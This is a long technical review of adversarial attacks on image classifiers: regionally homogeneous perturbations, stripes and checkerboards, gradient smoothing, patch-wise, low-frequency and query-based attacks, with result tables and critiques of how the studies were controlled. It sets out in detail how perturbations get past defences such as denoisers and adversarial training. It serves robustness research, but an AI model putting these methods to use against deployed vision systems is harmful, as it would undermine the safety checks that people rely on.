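*Square Attack* (2019), which fools a classifier by sending it many queries, has no such restriction. It starts from vertical stripes one pixel wide and draws the sign of each colour channel independently, so a stripe can have any of the eight colours. It then repeatedly changes a randomly placed square and keeps the changes that help. The initial stripes require no training or gradient, so they are similar to the random columns that Li and colleagues used as a baseline.

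### Structure and learning

Li and colleagues compared random columns and their trained pattern with two other ways of filling the same regions, all on the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 at ε = 16.

| How the attacker chooses the regions' values | Rise in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A random sign for each region | 14.0 |
| Direct optimisation against the source model | 19.4 |
| The module, trained with random noise as input | 19.3 |
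| The module, trained with loss gradients as input (RHP) | 24.6 |

Surprisingly, the random columns achieve 57% of the full method's effect without any learning. DIM, the strongest baseline, tailors its perturbation to each image but adds only 10.8 points on the same target when the attacker computes it on Inception v3. Universal perturbations trained without regions add much less, with 1.9 points for the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and 3.8 for a generator network by Poursaeed and colleagues.

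On this model, structure alone works better than learning alone. Adding learning to the structure gains another 5 to 11 points, depending on how the learning is done.

There is no control with independent noise at ε = 16 on the same target. Any noise of that size does some damage, which must be subtracted from the 14.0 points to find the effect of the columns. It is also unclear whether a random column gets one sign for all three channels, which would only make it lighter or darker, or one sign per channel.

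Other groups have made the comparison with static on naturally trained models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, tested whether more homogeneous noise works better when no gradient is involved. They compared noise that adds a random +ε or −ε to randomly chosen pixel values with noise that gives a whole line of the image a single random sign. The line noise had the higher success rate throughout, averaged over ten classifiers, and its lead grew as the noise covered more of the image. However, the two kinds of noise also differ in colour, because each colour channel has its own sign in the static, while all three channels share one in the lines.

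Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, found a large gap with regular lines. They attacked eight naturally trained classifiers at a budget of 25.5 and measured the average accuracy that was left:

| Pattern | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 67.3% |
| Horizontal lines | 35.9% |
| Vertical lines | 32.3% |
| Checkerboard | 25.3% |

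The lines are two pixels wide and the checkerboard squares are 2 × 2 pixels. Part of the gap may be due to the magnitude of the perturbations rather than their structure. If the noise is uniformly distributed between −ε and +ε, as its name suggests, its root mean square is only 58% of that of the lines, which use the full budget everywhere. But a gap of more than 30 points seems too large for that alone to explain.

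The results for *Square Attack* also show that undefended networks are sensitive to stripes. On a naturally trained ResNet-50 at a budget of 12.75, starting from random stripes instead of independent random noise cut the median number of queries from 26 to 11. On VGG-16, also naturally trained, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. Sensitivity to stripes is therefore not limited to defended models, and the result on the ensemble-trained model shows that this form of adversarial training leaves much of it in place.

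RHP's 5-point lead over the module trained on random noise is the more puzzling part of the ablation, because the two differ only in what goes into the module during training and both end up as a fixed set of columns. Li and colleagues attribute the lead to the starting point, since training on real gradients begins from a perturbation that already works. That is plausible, as training can settle on different patterns depending on where it begins. Direct optimisation also falls short of RHP, although it can adjust the regions' values without going through the module. Either a higher loss on the source model doesn't guarantee a better transfer attack, or the optimisation got stuck. The losses on the source model would help to distinguish these explanations, but the comparison includes only the error on the target.

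Luck in the training run is another candidate. The first version of the paper has an appendix in which Li and colleagues vary the number of regions from 4 to 1,196, where GPU memory set the upper limit. These are some of the results on the same ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet:

| Regions | Parameters in the module | Rise in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,196 | 2,404 | 21.5 |
| 598 | 1,208 | 24.4 |
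| 299 | 610 | 24.6 |
| 150 | 312 | 24.0 |
| 75 | 162 | 24.3 |
| 50 | 112 | 20.1 |
| 38 | 88 | 11.7 |
| 25 | 62 | 18.1 |
| 17 | 46 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.3 |

The number of regions hardly matters between 75 and 598, so the columns don't need to be exactly one pixel wide. With only four regions, the perturbation is close to a change of tint, and the model handles it almost perfectly.

Oddly, the attack does much worse with 38 regions than with either 50 or 25. The drop appears on seven of the nine defended models, so it is not an accident of the test on one of them. Either bands of about eight pixels happen to work badly against these networks, or that training run produced a poor pattern. If single runs can differ by several points, a 5-point lead in the ablation is less secure than it looks. The trained patterns' lead over random columns is uncertain for the same reason, though RHP's lead is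 larger, at 10.6 points. Repeating each method with several random seeds would settle this, but Li and colleagues give only one figure for each.

The choice of structure may matter as much as the training. Zhang, Benz and colleagues took a plain checkerboard with 16 × 16 squares and set it against the published results for RHP on three defences, again at ε = 16:

| Defence | Error under RHP | Error under the checkerboard |
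|---|---|---|
| Total variance minimisation | 70.4% | 72.8% |
| HGD, the learned denoiser | 45.4% | 53.4% |
| Random resizing and padding | 43.2% | 57.1% |

The checkerboard needs no training, yet it beats the RHP pattern against all three defences, including by 13.9 points on random resizing and padding. The comparison somewhat favours the checkerboard, because Zhang, Benz and colleagues enlarged its squares from 2 × 2 to get past these defences, while the RHP pattern kept its default columns. They also calculated the RHP errors from the published tables rather than running both attacks on the same images. A fairer comparison would be to train the module with 16 × 16 blocks as its regions and test whether this produces a better pattern than alternating signs.

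Zhang, Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with drawings. They drew concentric circles, squares and rhombuses with ordinary plotting software, then shrank the drawing and tiled it across the image. Their attack also blurs the photograph slightly, so that the drawing's fine detail replaces some of the photograph's own, and keeps the total change within ε. At ε = 16, the circles fooled ten naturally trained classifiers on an average of 88.7% of images. Success rose quickly with the number of tiles up to a 4 × 4 arrangement, and with the number of circles in each tile up to about eight.

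With larger tiles, the circles also fooled the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet on 47.7% of images. The model had misclassified 0.8% of the images before the attack. Because of the blurring, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the added pattern, but it does show that an attacker can reach this rate on this model without a gradient or training images. Circles are not homogeneous by column or by row, so the property that makes a pattern effective must be broader than the partitions that Li and colleagues tried.

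### Partitions and the classes they produce

Li and colleagues trained the module separately with each of their four partitions: columns, rows, grid blocks and slanted bands. They tested it on six defended models, the three ensemble-trained ones and the three that clean or transform the input. All four partitions beat DIM and were almost equally effective, so the default of one region per column is a convenience.

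The partitions did differ in the mistakes they caused. The attack has no target class, since step 4 only pushes the loss up, and any wrong answer will do. Yet the wrong answers clustered:

| Regions | Most frequent wrong classes, in order |
|---|---|
| Columns | harp, window screen, theatre curtain |
| Rows | window screen, window shade, bubble |
| Grid | quilt, shower curtain, container ship |
| Slanted bands | stole, handkerchief, quilt |

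The connection is easy to see for most of the classes. A harp has vertical strings, theatre curtains hang in vertical folds, and quilts and stacked containers form grids. Bubble is harder to explain. Li and colleagues took the lists as a hint that regionally homogeneous perturbations attack the low-level part of a network, the early layers that respond to edges and textures. They present this as a preliminary hypothesis, without proof. They also report only the ranking of the classes, not the share of wrong answers each accounted for.

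Other universal perturbations can push a very high share of images into one class. Zhang, Benz and colleagues made a universal perturbation for VGG-16 at a budget of 10 that changed the prediction on 97.4% of ImageNet's validation images. The network classified 90.1% of all the images as "brain coral". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had noticed such dominant labels earlier and suggested that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues argue that if this were the reason, random noise should often lead to brain coral too. They tried noise that changed 42.7% of predictions, but only 0.1% of images became brain coral, as expected by chance among 1,000 classes.

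Their own explanation is that the network, in effect, classifies the perturbation and treats the photograph as background. They fed the perturbation to the network without any photograph and compared the class scores with the average scores for photographs plus perturbation. Both sets of scores ranked the classes in almost exactly the same order. They also compared the network's internal responses at each layer. In the first few layers, the response to an attacked photograph resembles the response to the clean photograph, but in most later layers it resembles the response to the perturbation.

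The dominant label also changes with the training images. The paper's supplement reports perturbations that Zhang, Benz and colleagues trained on photographs of a single class. The dominant label was brain coral after training on carbonara, candle after training on quilts and peacock after training on accordions. Fixed differences in the size of the classes' regions would not produce this change.

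None of these labels obviously resembles the training class, even though the optimiser could choose any pattern in that case. A fixed geometry seems to give it less freedom. Most networks classify the plain 2 × 2 checkerboard, shown by itself, as "window screen", and photographs of that class contain fine checkerboards. Li and colleagues also list window screen for both columns and rows. Since nobody optimised the checkerboard, its class must come from its geometry, so the classes in the table above probably depend more on the partition than on the training. Checking which classes random columns produce would test this directly.

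On VGG-16, Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that random noise noticeably affects only the shallow layers, whereas the checkerboard has its largest influence in the intermediate ones. This qualifies the hypothesis about low-level features. A repeating pattern may enter the network through the detectors for edges and textures, but random noise affects those too. The pattern differs from noise because later layers can assemble it into something they were trained to recognise.

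If the perturbation works by outweighing the photograph, photographs with strong patterns should be the hardest to attack, and there is some evidence that they are. Zhang, Benz and colleagues made five universal perturbations for VGG-16 in separate runs, and each failed on roughly 1,300 to 1,400 of the 50,000 validation images. Any two perturbations failed on more than 1,000 of the same images, whereas independent failures would overlap on about 35. The resistant photographs tended to have more edges, contrast and repetitive content.

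*TRM-UAP*, by Liu, Feng and colleagues, tests the role of early layers more directly. Their method makes a universal perturbation without any photographs by increasing the responses of chosen layers in a network. When they used the first 80% of VGG-16's convolutional layers, theatre curtain was both the top class for the perturbation alone and the most common label for attacked images, with shower curtain and spider web further down both lists. When they used only the last 20%, the top class for the perturbation alone was obelisk, and the most common label for attacked images was brass.

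Without the early layers, the match between the two labels weakens. Liu, Feng and colleagues conclude that it disappears, but the three most common labels for the attacked images (brass, jigsaw puzzle and obelisk) are all among the ten highest-scoring classes for the perturbation alone. Still, curtains and webs appear with the early layers, and objects and buildings appear without them, as one would expect from the hypothesis of Li and colleagues. They inferred from it that if networks for different tasks share their low-level features, a perturbation made on a segmentation model should also work on an object detector, and they then tried this.

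## Other ways to correlate neighbouring pixels

Li and colleagues draw their regions before the attack begins and produce one pattern for all images, but an attacker can correlate neighbouring pixels without doing either. The attacker can smooth the gradient, let each pixel influence the ones around it, remove high frequencies, or search only among patterns that are already coarse. These methods differ in which pixels they tie together and how strictly.

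### Smoothing the gradient

The simplest method averages each pixel's gradient with those of its neighbours before taking the sign. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, arrived at it indirectly. They mapped which parts of an image several classifiers rely on, and found that naturally trained models rely on similar parts while defended models rely on different ones. A perturbation fitted closely to one model and one image may therefore miss what matters to a defended model. Their remedy was to look for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image at once, by maximising

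Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · L(Tᵢⱼ(x_adv), y)

where Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of that copy. With shifts of up to 7 pixels each way there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies, and each needs its own gradient. To avoid this cost, Dong, Pang and colleagues assume that the gradient at a shifted image is about the same as the gradient at the original. Averaging over the copies then reduces to convolving a single gradient with a kernel W made of the weights:

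x_adv = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL(x, y))

Suppose three neighbouring pixels in a row have gradients 3, −1 and 2, and the kernel's weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The smoothed gradient of the middle pixel is 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the attack raises that pixel instead of lowering it.

The assumption behind the shortcut is doubtful. Dong, Pang and colleagues justify it on the grounds that convolutional networks tend to recognise an object wherever it is, and show that the average loss hardly changes over shifts of up to 10 pixels. But if the loss didn't depend on position, the gradient would shift with the image. Shifting it back, as the derivation requires, would give the original gradient for every copy, and the average would be no smoother. The smoothing comes from assuming that the gradient stays in place when the image shifts, which a test of the loss can't confirm. It is safer to treat the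 attack as a smoothing filter that happens to work well.

The filter strongly correlates nearby pixels. If the gradient were Gaussian white noise, a uniform 15 × 15 kernel would give adjacent pixels a correlation of 14/15, because their windows share 14 of 15 columns. Their signs would agree about 88% of the time, compared with 50% without smoothing. The signs of pixels 15 or more apart in a row would agree only by chance. Each pixel has its own window, so there are no borders between regions.

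The shape of the kernel affects the attack's success almost as much as using one at all. Dong, Pang and colleagues tested three kernels in DIM, the diverse-input attack with momentum, computing perturbations on Inception v3 at ε = 16. The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 misclassified 13.0% of the images when the attack used no kernel, 25.6% with a uniform kernel, 34.9% with one whose weights fall off linearly from the centre, and 37.4% with a Gaussian. They also varied the width of the Gaussian kernel from 1 to 21 pixels. Success against defended models rose until the kernel reached about 15 × 15, then levelled off. For naturally trained targets they used a smaller kernel, 7 × 7.

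### Passing the overflow to the neighbours

An ordinary iterative attack sets its step size to the perturbation budget ε divided by the number of steps. With ε = 16 and 10 steps, each step changes a pixel by 1.6, so a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the step size by an amplification factor. With a factor of 10, every step is 16 and many pixels soon exceed the budget. The patch-wise attack uses the excess, which other attacks would clip off and discard, to change the surrounding pixels.

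In one example, a pixel has a positive gradient in the first two steps. Its eight neighbours each have a negative gradient in the first step and a positive one in the second, and no other pixel nearby overshoots.

1. The first step takes the pixel to +16 and its neighbours to −16. Nothing exceeds the budget yet.
2. The second step takes the pixel's running total to 32, which is 16 too much, and brings the neighbours back to 0.
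3. A 3 × 3 kernel, with 0 at the centre and 1/8 everywhere else, spreads the overflow. Each neighbour receives 16/8 = 2.
4. The attack takes the sign of that 2 and multiplies it by a second factor, also 16, so each neighbour moves up by 16.
5. Clipping returns the pixel itself to +16, and the whole 3 × 3 block now has the same value.

Because step 4 takes the sign, an overflow of 0.01 would push the neighbours just as hard. Only the balance of positive and negative overflow around a pixel matters. This may be why replacing the uniform kernel with a Gaussian changed the success rate by only about 1%, whereas the kernel's shape had a large effect in gradient smoothing.

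The push doesn't reverse a neighbour that has a steady gradient of its own. A neighbour that went down in both steps would be at −32 before the push and −16 after it, which is still at the lower limit. The push mainly determines the direction of pixels whose gradients keep changing sign, so the attack's regions form around pixels with steady gradients and differ from image to image.

Gao and colleagues tested how far the overflow should spread:

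| Source model | Target model | Best kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally trained | Naturally trained | 3 × 3 |
| Naturally trained | Ensemble-trained | 7 × 7 |
| Naturally trained | Feature denoising | 21 × 21 |
| Feature denoising | Feature denoising | 3 × 3 |

The last two rows have the same targets, so the difference must come from the source. Gradients of adversarially trained models are already coarse, so a perturbation computed on one probably has most of the structure that a wide kernel would add. An attacker with a naturally trained source has to add that structure. However, the 21 × 21 kernel was only slightly better than smaller ones, and few perturbations from naturally trained sources fool the feature-denoising models. Against naturally trained targets, every increase in kernel size beyond 3 × 3 lowered the success rate, so correlating pixels more widely makes the attack less successful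 when source and target are sensitive to the same fine detail.

In a follow-up, *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020), the same group describes patch-wise noise as "regionally homogeneous". The term fits only loosely, because the attack doesn't partition the image or force any set of pixels to share the same perturbation. The follow-up covers targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class. Large steps can carry the image past the small set of images that different models would all assign to that class. Gao and colleagues therefore soften the source models' output probabilities by dividing the class scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. In one example, an Inception v3 that the attack had no access to gave the target class a probability below 0.02% with the original method and 99.99% with the new one.

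### Masking the cosine transform

The low-frequency attack of Sharma and colleagues keeps only the n × n lowest terms of the perturbation's cosine transform. They apply this mask during the attack as well as at the end, by computing the gradient of

L(x + mask(δ), y)

with respect to the perturbation δ. The attack thus looks for the best perturbation among those that vary slowly, instead of finding an ordinary one and blurring it afterwards. Since the mask is a linear filter, this gradient is the ordinary gradient with its high-frequency terms removed. In practice, the method is close to smoothing with a kernel.

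The constraint is looser than "low frequency" may suggest. At n = 128 on an image 299 pixels wide, the shortest wave allowed repeats about every 4.7 pixels, so the perturbation can still go from its highest to its lowest value within three pixels. At n = 32, the smallest setting tested, the shortest wave repeats about every 19 pixels.

Any such mask also leaves the attacker fewer values to choose, which might help by itself. Sharma and colleagues tested this with masks that keep the same number of terms, chosen from the middle frequencies or at random, and with one that keeps high frequencies. The low-frequency mask did best in white-box, grey-box and transfer attacks, so having fewer choices can't explain the result. Li and colleagues' four partitions lack an equivalent control. Assigning the pixels to 299 regions at random would provide one, because it leaves the attacker as few choices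 as columns do but produces a pattern that looks like static.

Sharma and colleagues also found that people can see low-frequency perturbations at ε = 16, so a smooth pattern may still be visible at a budget small enough to hide high-frequency noise.

### Searching with queries

Correlating pixels also reduces the number of queries needed by an attacker who can only send images to a model and observe the outputs. Estimating a gradient by trial and error takes more queries when the gradient has more independent values, and tying pixels together leaves fewer values to estimate.

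The gradient estimate can be rough. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, gave a random 20% of the values in a single-step attack the correct sign and the rest random signs, and still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. They also found that neighbouring gradient values are similar, so averaging the gradient over square tiles leaves its direction much the same. Their attack therefore estimates one value per tile and colour channel. With tiles of 13 × 13 pixels, a 299 × 299 image would need 1,587 values instead of 268,203. All pixels in a tile change together, as in Li and colleagues' grid partition, but the attacker computes a new pattern for each image.

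The attack also reuses its estimate from one step to the next, because successive gradients are alike. Ilyas and colleagues report the effect of each idea on Inception v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image:

| Attack | Average queries when successful | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method (NES) | 1,735 | 22.2% |
| Reusing the previous estimate | 1,781 | 11.6% |
| Reusing the estimate, with tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% |

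*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) draws its trial noise from low frequencies by putting random numbers in only the lowest cosine terms. Random noise of a given size fooled a ResNet-50 most often when they kept the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction (1/64 of all terms), and least often when they kept every term.

Effective perturbations still exist in a much smaller space. An attack with full access to the model succeeded on every image when limited to 2,352 values instead of 150,528, although the mean squared change was 2.5 times as large. When limited to 147 values, it succeeded on 56% of images.

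Restricting the noise to low frequencies reduced the number of queries that two existing attacks needed. The boundary attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original, learning from each query only whether the label is still wrong. Its median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128. NES estimates gradients from the model's scores, and here it had to make the model predict a particular wrong class. Its median fell from 22,389 to 12,444.

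Low-frequency perturbations also worked against simple cleaning steps. When Guo, Frank and Weinberger placed JPEG compression or a reduction to 3 bits per colour value in front of the classifier, the ordinary boundary attack made no progress. The low-frequency version reduced the root mean square change to about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale within 30,000 queries, without using information about which transformation was in place.

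*Square Attack* starts from random stripes and then tries randomly placed squares. It doesn't estimate a gradient, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains that the squares shrink on a fixed schedule and that each change uses the whole perturbation budget. Later squares overlap earlier ones, leaving irregular patches of a single colour. On ImageNet, the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier method with the same kind of budget.

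*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its regions from the image itself and assumes that the attacker sees only the top label. The attack divides the image into small blocks, applies the cosine transform to each and adds random noise, with more noise at the frequencies that vary most from block to block. The signs of the resulting change form the starting pattern, which contains long runs of equal sign. The attack then flips whole runs, which on ImageNet reduces about 150,000 separate values to 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 runs for blocks 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide. Earlier methods cut the image into equal pieces, which can split a run or combine pixels whose effects cancel.

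Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured how far they had to move along different starting patterns before a ResNet-50 made a mistake. These are the medians, converted to the 0 to 255 scale:

| Starting pattern | Largest change to any value | Root mean square change |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 87 | 31 |
| Uniform noise | 81 | 32 |
| Random coloured squares | 21 | 21 |
| Runs of alternating sign | 18 | 18 |
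| Block-cosine noise | 18 | 17 |

The middle column exaggerates the benefit of structure, because most values in Gaussian or uniform noise are far below the largest. Measured by root mean square, the coarse patterns need a little over half as much change as static. The runs of alternating sign do almost as well as noise fitted to the image, even though they don't depend on it. Stripes and checkerboards also give strong results on other undefended networks.

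### Structure from a learned model

Attackers can also use a neural network to correlate neighbouring pixels. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses the part of the image generator Stable Diffusion that compresses an image into a small array of numbers, called a latent code, and decodes it again. The attack adjusts the code over 150 steps to raise a source classifier's loss, randomly resizing and cropping the decoded image before each loss calculation. Small changes to the code decode into smooth changes to the picture. The perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies than those of any of the seven attacks used for comparison.

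The success rates are high. The first two columns below show averages over nine classifiers, including the source, and the next two show averages over five defences, including adversarial training, HGD and purification with a diffusion model. The last column gives the typical perturbation size, converted from the average image quality that Shaar and colleagues report.

| Source | Classifiers: latent attack | Classifiers: best other attack | Defences: latent attack | Defences: best other attack | Root mean square change |
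|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 83.4% | 70.8% | 47.9% | 20 |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4% | 90.6% | 74.0% | 53.5% | 20 |
| VGG-16 | 98.4% | 79.3% | 87.5% | 53.2% | 29 |

A perturbation within the stated budget of ε = 16 could not have a root mean square above 16. Shaar and colleagues penalise changes beyond the budget but do not forbid them, and the penalty seems to have little effect. The average success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% as the budget varied from 4 to 32. Encoding and decoding an image with no attack changes it by about 13. The strongest other attack on the defences from ResNet-50 has a root mean square of about 11.5, so much of the latent attack's lead may come from the size of its perturbation.

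Their smoothing experiment has the same problem. They blurred the change to the latent code every ten steps, and a stronger blur lowered the success rate from 97.8% to 82.3%. But it also brought the images closer to the originals, so the drop doesn't show that smoother perturbations are weaker at equal size. The attack takes 38 seconds per image, compared with half a second for the fastest alternative.

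Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, look for structure in the rank of perturbations. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent. Low rank is a different property from correlation between neighbours. Random columns have rank 1 in each colour channel because every row is the same, but a one-pixel checkerboard also has rank 1, although no two adjacent pixels agree.

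Their theoretical argument uses yet another meaning of rank. A loss gradient is a combination of the class-score gradients, so for 1,000 classes it lies in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions. That space changes with the image, and even a single direction in it can look like static when arranged as a picture. Their experiment on the pictures themselves is more relevant. They rebuilt perturbations from the strongest 20% of their matrix components, and the median size needed rose only from 2.27 to 2.44.

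The attack itself doesn't set a rank. Liu, Shi and colleagues compute gradients on a separate DenseNet-121 for 9,000 images, emphasise the areas that matter most to its predictions, and train an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct them. An existing query attack then draws its random trial directions in the compressed space and decodes them into pixels. With HopSkipJump, an attack that sees only labels, the median perturbation needed to fool each model shrank considerably. Sizes here are Euclidean lengths, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

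| Target | Ordinary attack | With the compressed space |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 2.05 | 1.40 |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 2.64 | 0.82 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, bird species | 2.95 | 0.88 |

Adversarial training hardly helped the bird classifier in either column. The attack's gains were smaller on adversarially trained ImageNet models. At a budget of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, one model's accuracy fell from 58% under the ordinary attack to 47%, and another's from 76% to 59%.

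It is unclear how much of this gain comes from low rank. When Liu, Shi and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, which finds the best linear space of a given dimension, the attack did about as well as the unmodified one. Low rank is a property of linear spaces, so the linear method should have captured it. The autoencoder may have learned something simpler, such as smoothness. Their main comparisons are with unmodified attacks, so they don't rule out that plain low-frequency noise would achieve much of the same gain.

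### How the methods compare

In this table, "hard" means the method changes all pixels in a region together, and "soft" means it only makes them more likely to change together.

| Method | Regions | Correlation | Pattern | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient transformer module | Fixed partition | Hard | Universal after training on many images | Source gradients in training, none afterwards |
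| Kernel smoothing | Window of fixed size around each pixel | Soft | One per image | Source gradients |
| Patch-wise attack | Form around pixels with steady gradients | Soft | One per image | Source gradients |
| Cosine mask | None, fixed range of frequencies | Soft | One per image | Source gradients |
| Low-frequency queries | None, fixed or chosen range of frequencies | Soft | One per image | Scores or labels |
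| Tiles | Fixed grid | Hard | One per image | Scores |
| Square Attack | Random squares that shrink | Hard within each new square | One per image | Scores |
| Flipping runs | Runs in a pattern based on the image | Hard | One per image | Labels |
| Latent code | Learned by an image generator | Soft | One per image | Source gradients and the generator |
| Compressed gradients | Learned from another model's gradients | Soft | One per image | Scores or labels, and the other model |

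Hard regions are most common in query attacks, where they reduce the number of queries needed. For attacks that use gradients, how strictly neighbouring pixels are tied together may matter less than the scale of the correlation. Sharma and colleagues replaced their cosine mask with a smoothing filter, and then with shrinking and re-enlarging the perturbation, and got similar results each time.

Thin columns don't fit this pattern. A cosine mask would remove much of their energy, yet they work against defended models. Any explanation of why defences fail against regional noise therefore has to account for noise that is coherent in only one direction.

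## White-box attacks on defended models and why regional noise works

Li and colleagues noticed the regional pattern in white-box attacks, where the coarse perturbations they showed came from the gradients of defended models. The attack they built on it, RHP, is a transfer attack that gets its columns from a chosen partition and a naturally trained model. Its success is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker with full access should do, because that attacker can follow the defended model's own gradient pixel by pixel.

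The pictures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they show which part of the image the model uses but don't show how easily coarse noise fools it. If a defence makes a model insensitive to fine static, an attacker with full access has only coarse changes left. The perturbation then looks coarse even if the defence has also made the model less sensitive to coarse changes. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images without their high frequencies and placed the same filter in front of it. Perturbations computed on this model were mostly low-frequency, as expected, since the gradient has to pass back through the filter.

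### The limit on a restricted attack

Let B be the set of all perturbations within the budget ε, and let R be the ones that are also constant within each region. Every member of R belongs to B, so

max over δ in R of L(x + δ, y) ≤ max over δ in B of L(x + δ, y)

The same holds for success rates. An unrestricted attacker could use any regional perturbation that fools the model, so with a perfect search, restricting a white-box attack to regions or low frequencies cannot make it stronger. When a restricted white-box attack does better in an experiment, the unrestricted search must have missed successful perturbations.

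Real searches fall well short of the best perturbation because they take few steps and because the gradient at one point can be a poor guide to the loss further away. Suppose that raising any pixel in a region would increase the loss at a steady rate of 1, but the gradient at the starting image also contains independent noise at each pixel, with a standard deviation of 3. The sign of the gradient is then right for 63% of pixels and wrong for 37%, so a single step gets only 26% of the increase that the best unrestricted perturbation would achieve. Averaging the gradient over 9 neighbouring pixels before taking the sign raises this to 68%, and averaging over 25 raises it to 90%.

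The limit applies only when the attacker maximises the loss of the exact model under attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker maximises the loss of a source model, and in a grey-box attack, the loss of the classifier without its cleaning step. Restricting the perturbation can then help even if the search is perfect, by ruling out perturbations that fool only the model used in the search.

### Low-frequency attacks on an ensemble-trained model

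Sharma and colleagues compared restricted and unrestricted attacks in all these settings. They restricted the perturbation to low frequencies rather than to regions, so their results apply better to wide blocks than to thin columns, which lose more than half of their energy in the filter they used most. They attacked 1,000 images from the 2017 NIPS competition with the momentum method, with and without the frequency restriction. They used ε = 16 and either one or ten steps to cause any wrong answer, and ε = 32 and ten steps to cause a particular wrong answer.

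Their main target was the Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training that Li and colleagues also attacked. The four best defences in the competition all put a cleaning step in front of a group of classifiers that included this model. Sharma and colleagues put each of the four cleaning steps in front of the single model. These were the learned denoiser HGD, random resizing and padding, a set of shears, shifts, zooms and rotations, and median smoothing. The table gives the effect of the low-frequency mask on the attack's success:

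| Setting | One step, any wrong class | Ten steps, any wrong class | Ten steps, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, no cleaning step | Higher | No gain | Higher |
| Grey-box, average over four cleaning steps | Much higher | Much higher | Much higher |
| Transfer, with and without cleaning steps | Higher | Higher | Both attacks fail |

The white-box row closely fits the reasoning about the limit. With ten steps, the unrestricted attack already causes some wrong answer on nearly every image, so the mask doesn't help. The mask does help when the search is short (one step) or difficult (a chosen target class). It makes good perturbations quicker to find on this model.

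On NASNet-Large, a naturally trained classifier, the low-frequency mask made white-box attacks weaker. Sharma and colleagues point out that the masked attack does about equally well on the defended and undefended models, while the unrestricted attack does much better on the undefended one. Ensemble training therefore protects somewhat against unrestricted attacks but very little against low-frequency ones. They conclude that defended models are "roughly as vulnerable" to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones, though an attacker free to use any perturbation would still find the undefended model easier to attack.

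The masked perturbations may exceed the budget of 16. Filtering a pattern of +16 and −16 makes it overshoot near sharp edges by about 9% of the jump, so some values reach roughly 19. Sharma and colleagues apply the mask during and after the optimisation and don't mention clipping the result. Any overshoot would help the masked attack a little, but hardly enough to explain the large differences in the grey-box setting.

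In those grey-box tests, the low-frequency attack succeeded exactly as often with HGD as with no denoiser, even when it had to make the classifier output one chosen class out of 1,000. HGD had learned to remove perturbations that look like static, and it did not remove these low-frequency ones. An attacker who computed gradients through the denoiser might do as well without any mask, but this comparison is missing.

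Sharma and colleagues ran transfer attacks from four sources: Inception v3, a group of three naturally trained models, an adversarially trained Inception v3, and a group of three adversarially trained models. They tested each source against the defended model alone and behind each cleaning step, for a total of 20 pairs. The mask clearly raised untargeted success, and the cleaning steps again added almost no protection. The mask did not improve transfer between naturally trained models.

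When the source was adversarially trained, low-frequency attacks worked almost equally well on the defended targets and on NASNet-Large. This is partly because perturbations made on adversarially trained models should work well on targets with similar training.

### The opposite result on CIFAR-10

Sharma and colleagues repeated the test on a CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD adversarial training, using ten steps at ε = 8. Here the mask never raised success, and in two of the three settings each narrower mask lowered it further:

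| Cosine terms kept | White-box | Transfer from an adversarially trained model | Transfer from a naturally trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 × 24 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The classifier gets 12.9% of clean images wrong, and these figures seem to include those errors. If so, the attack raises the error rate by 41.7 percentage points without a mask and by 13.6 with the narrowest one, so that mask removes about two thirds of the attack's effect. The attack has almost no effect in the last column.

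The limit predicts a white-box decline for any competent search. The decline in the middle column is more informative because the limit does not apply to transfer attacks. On this model, restricting perturbations to low frequencies doesn't help an attacker even when the source is a different network.

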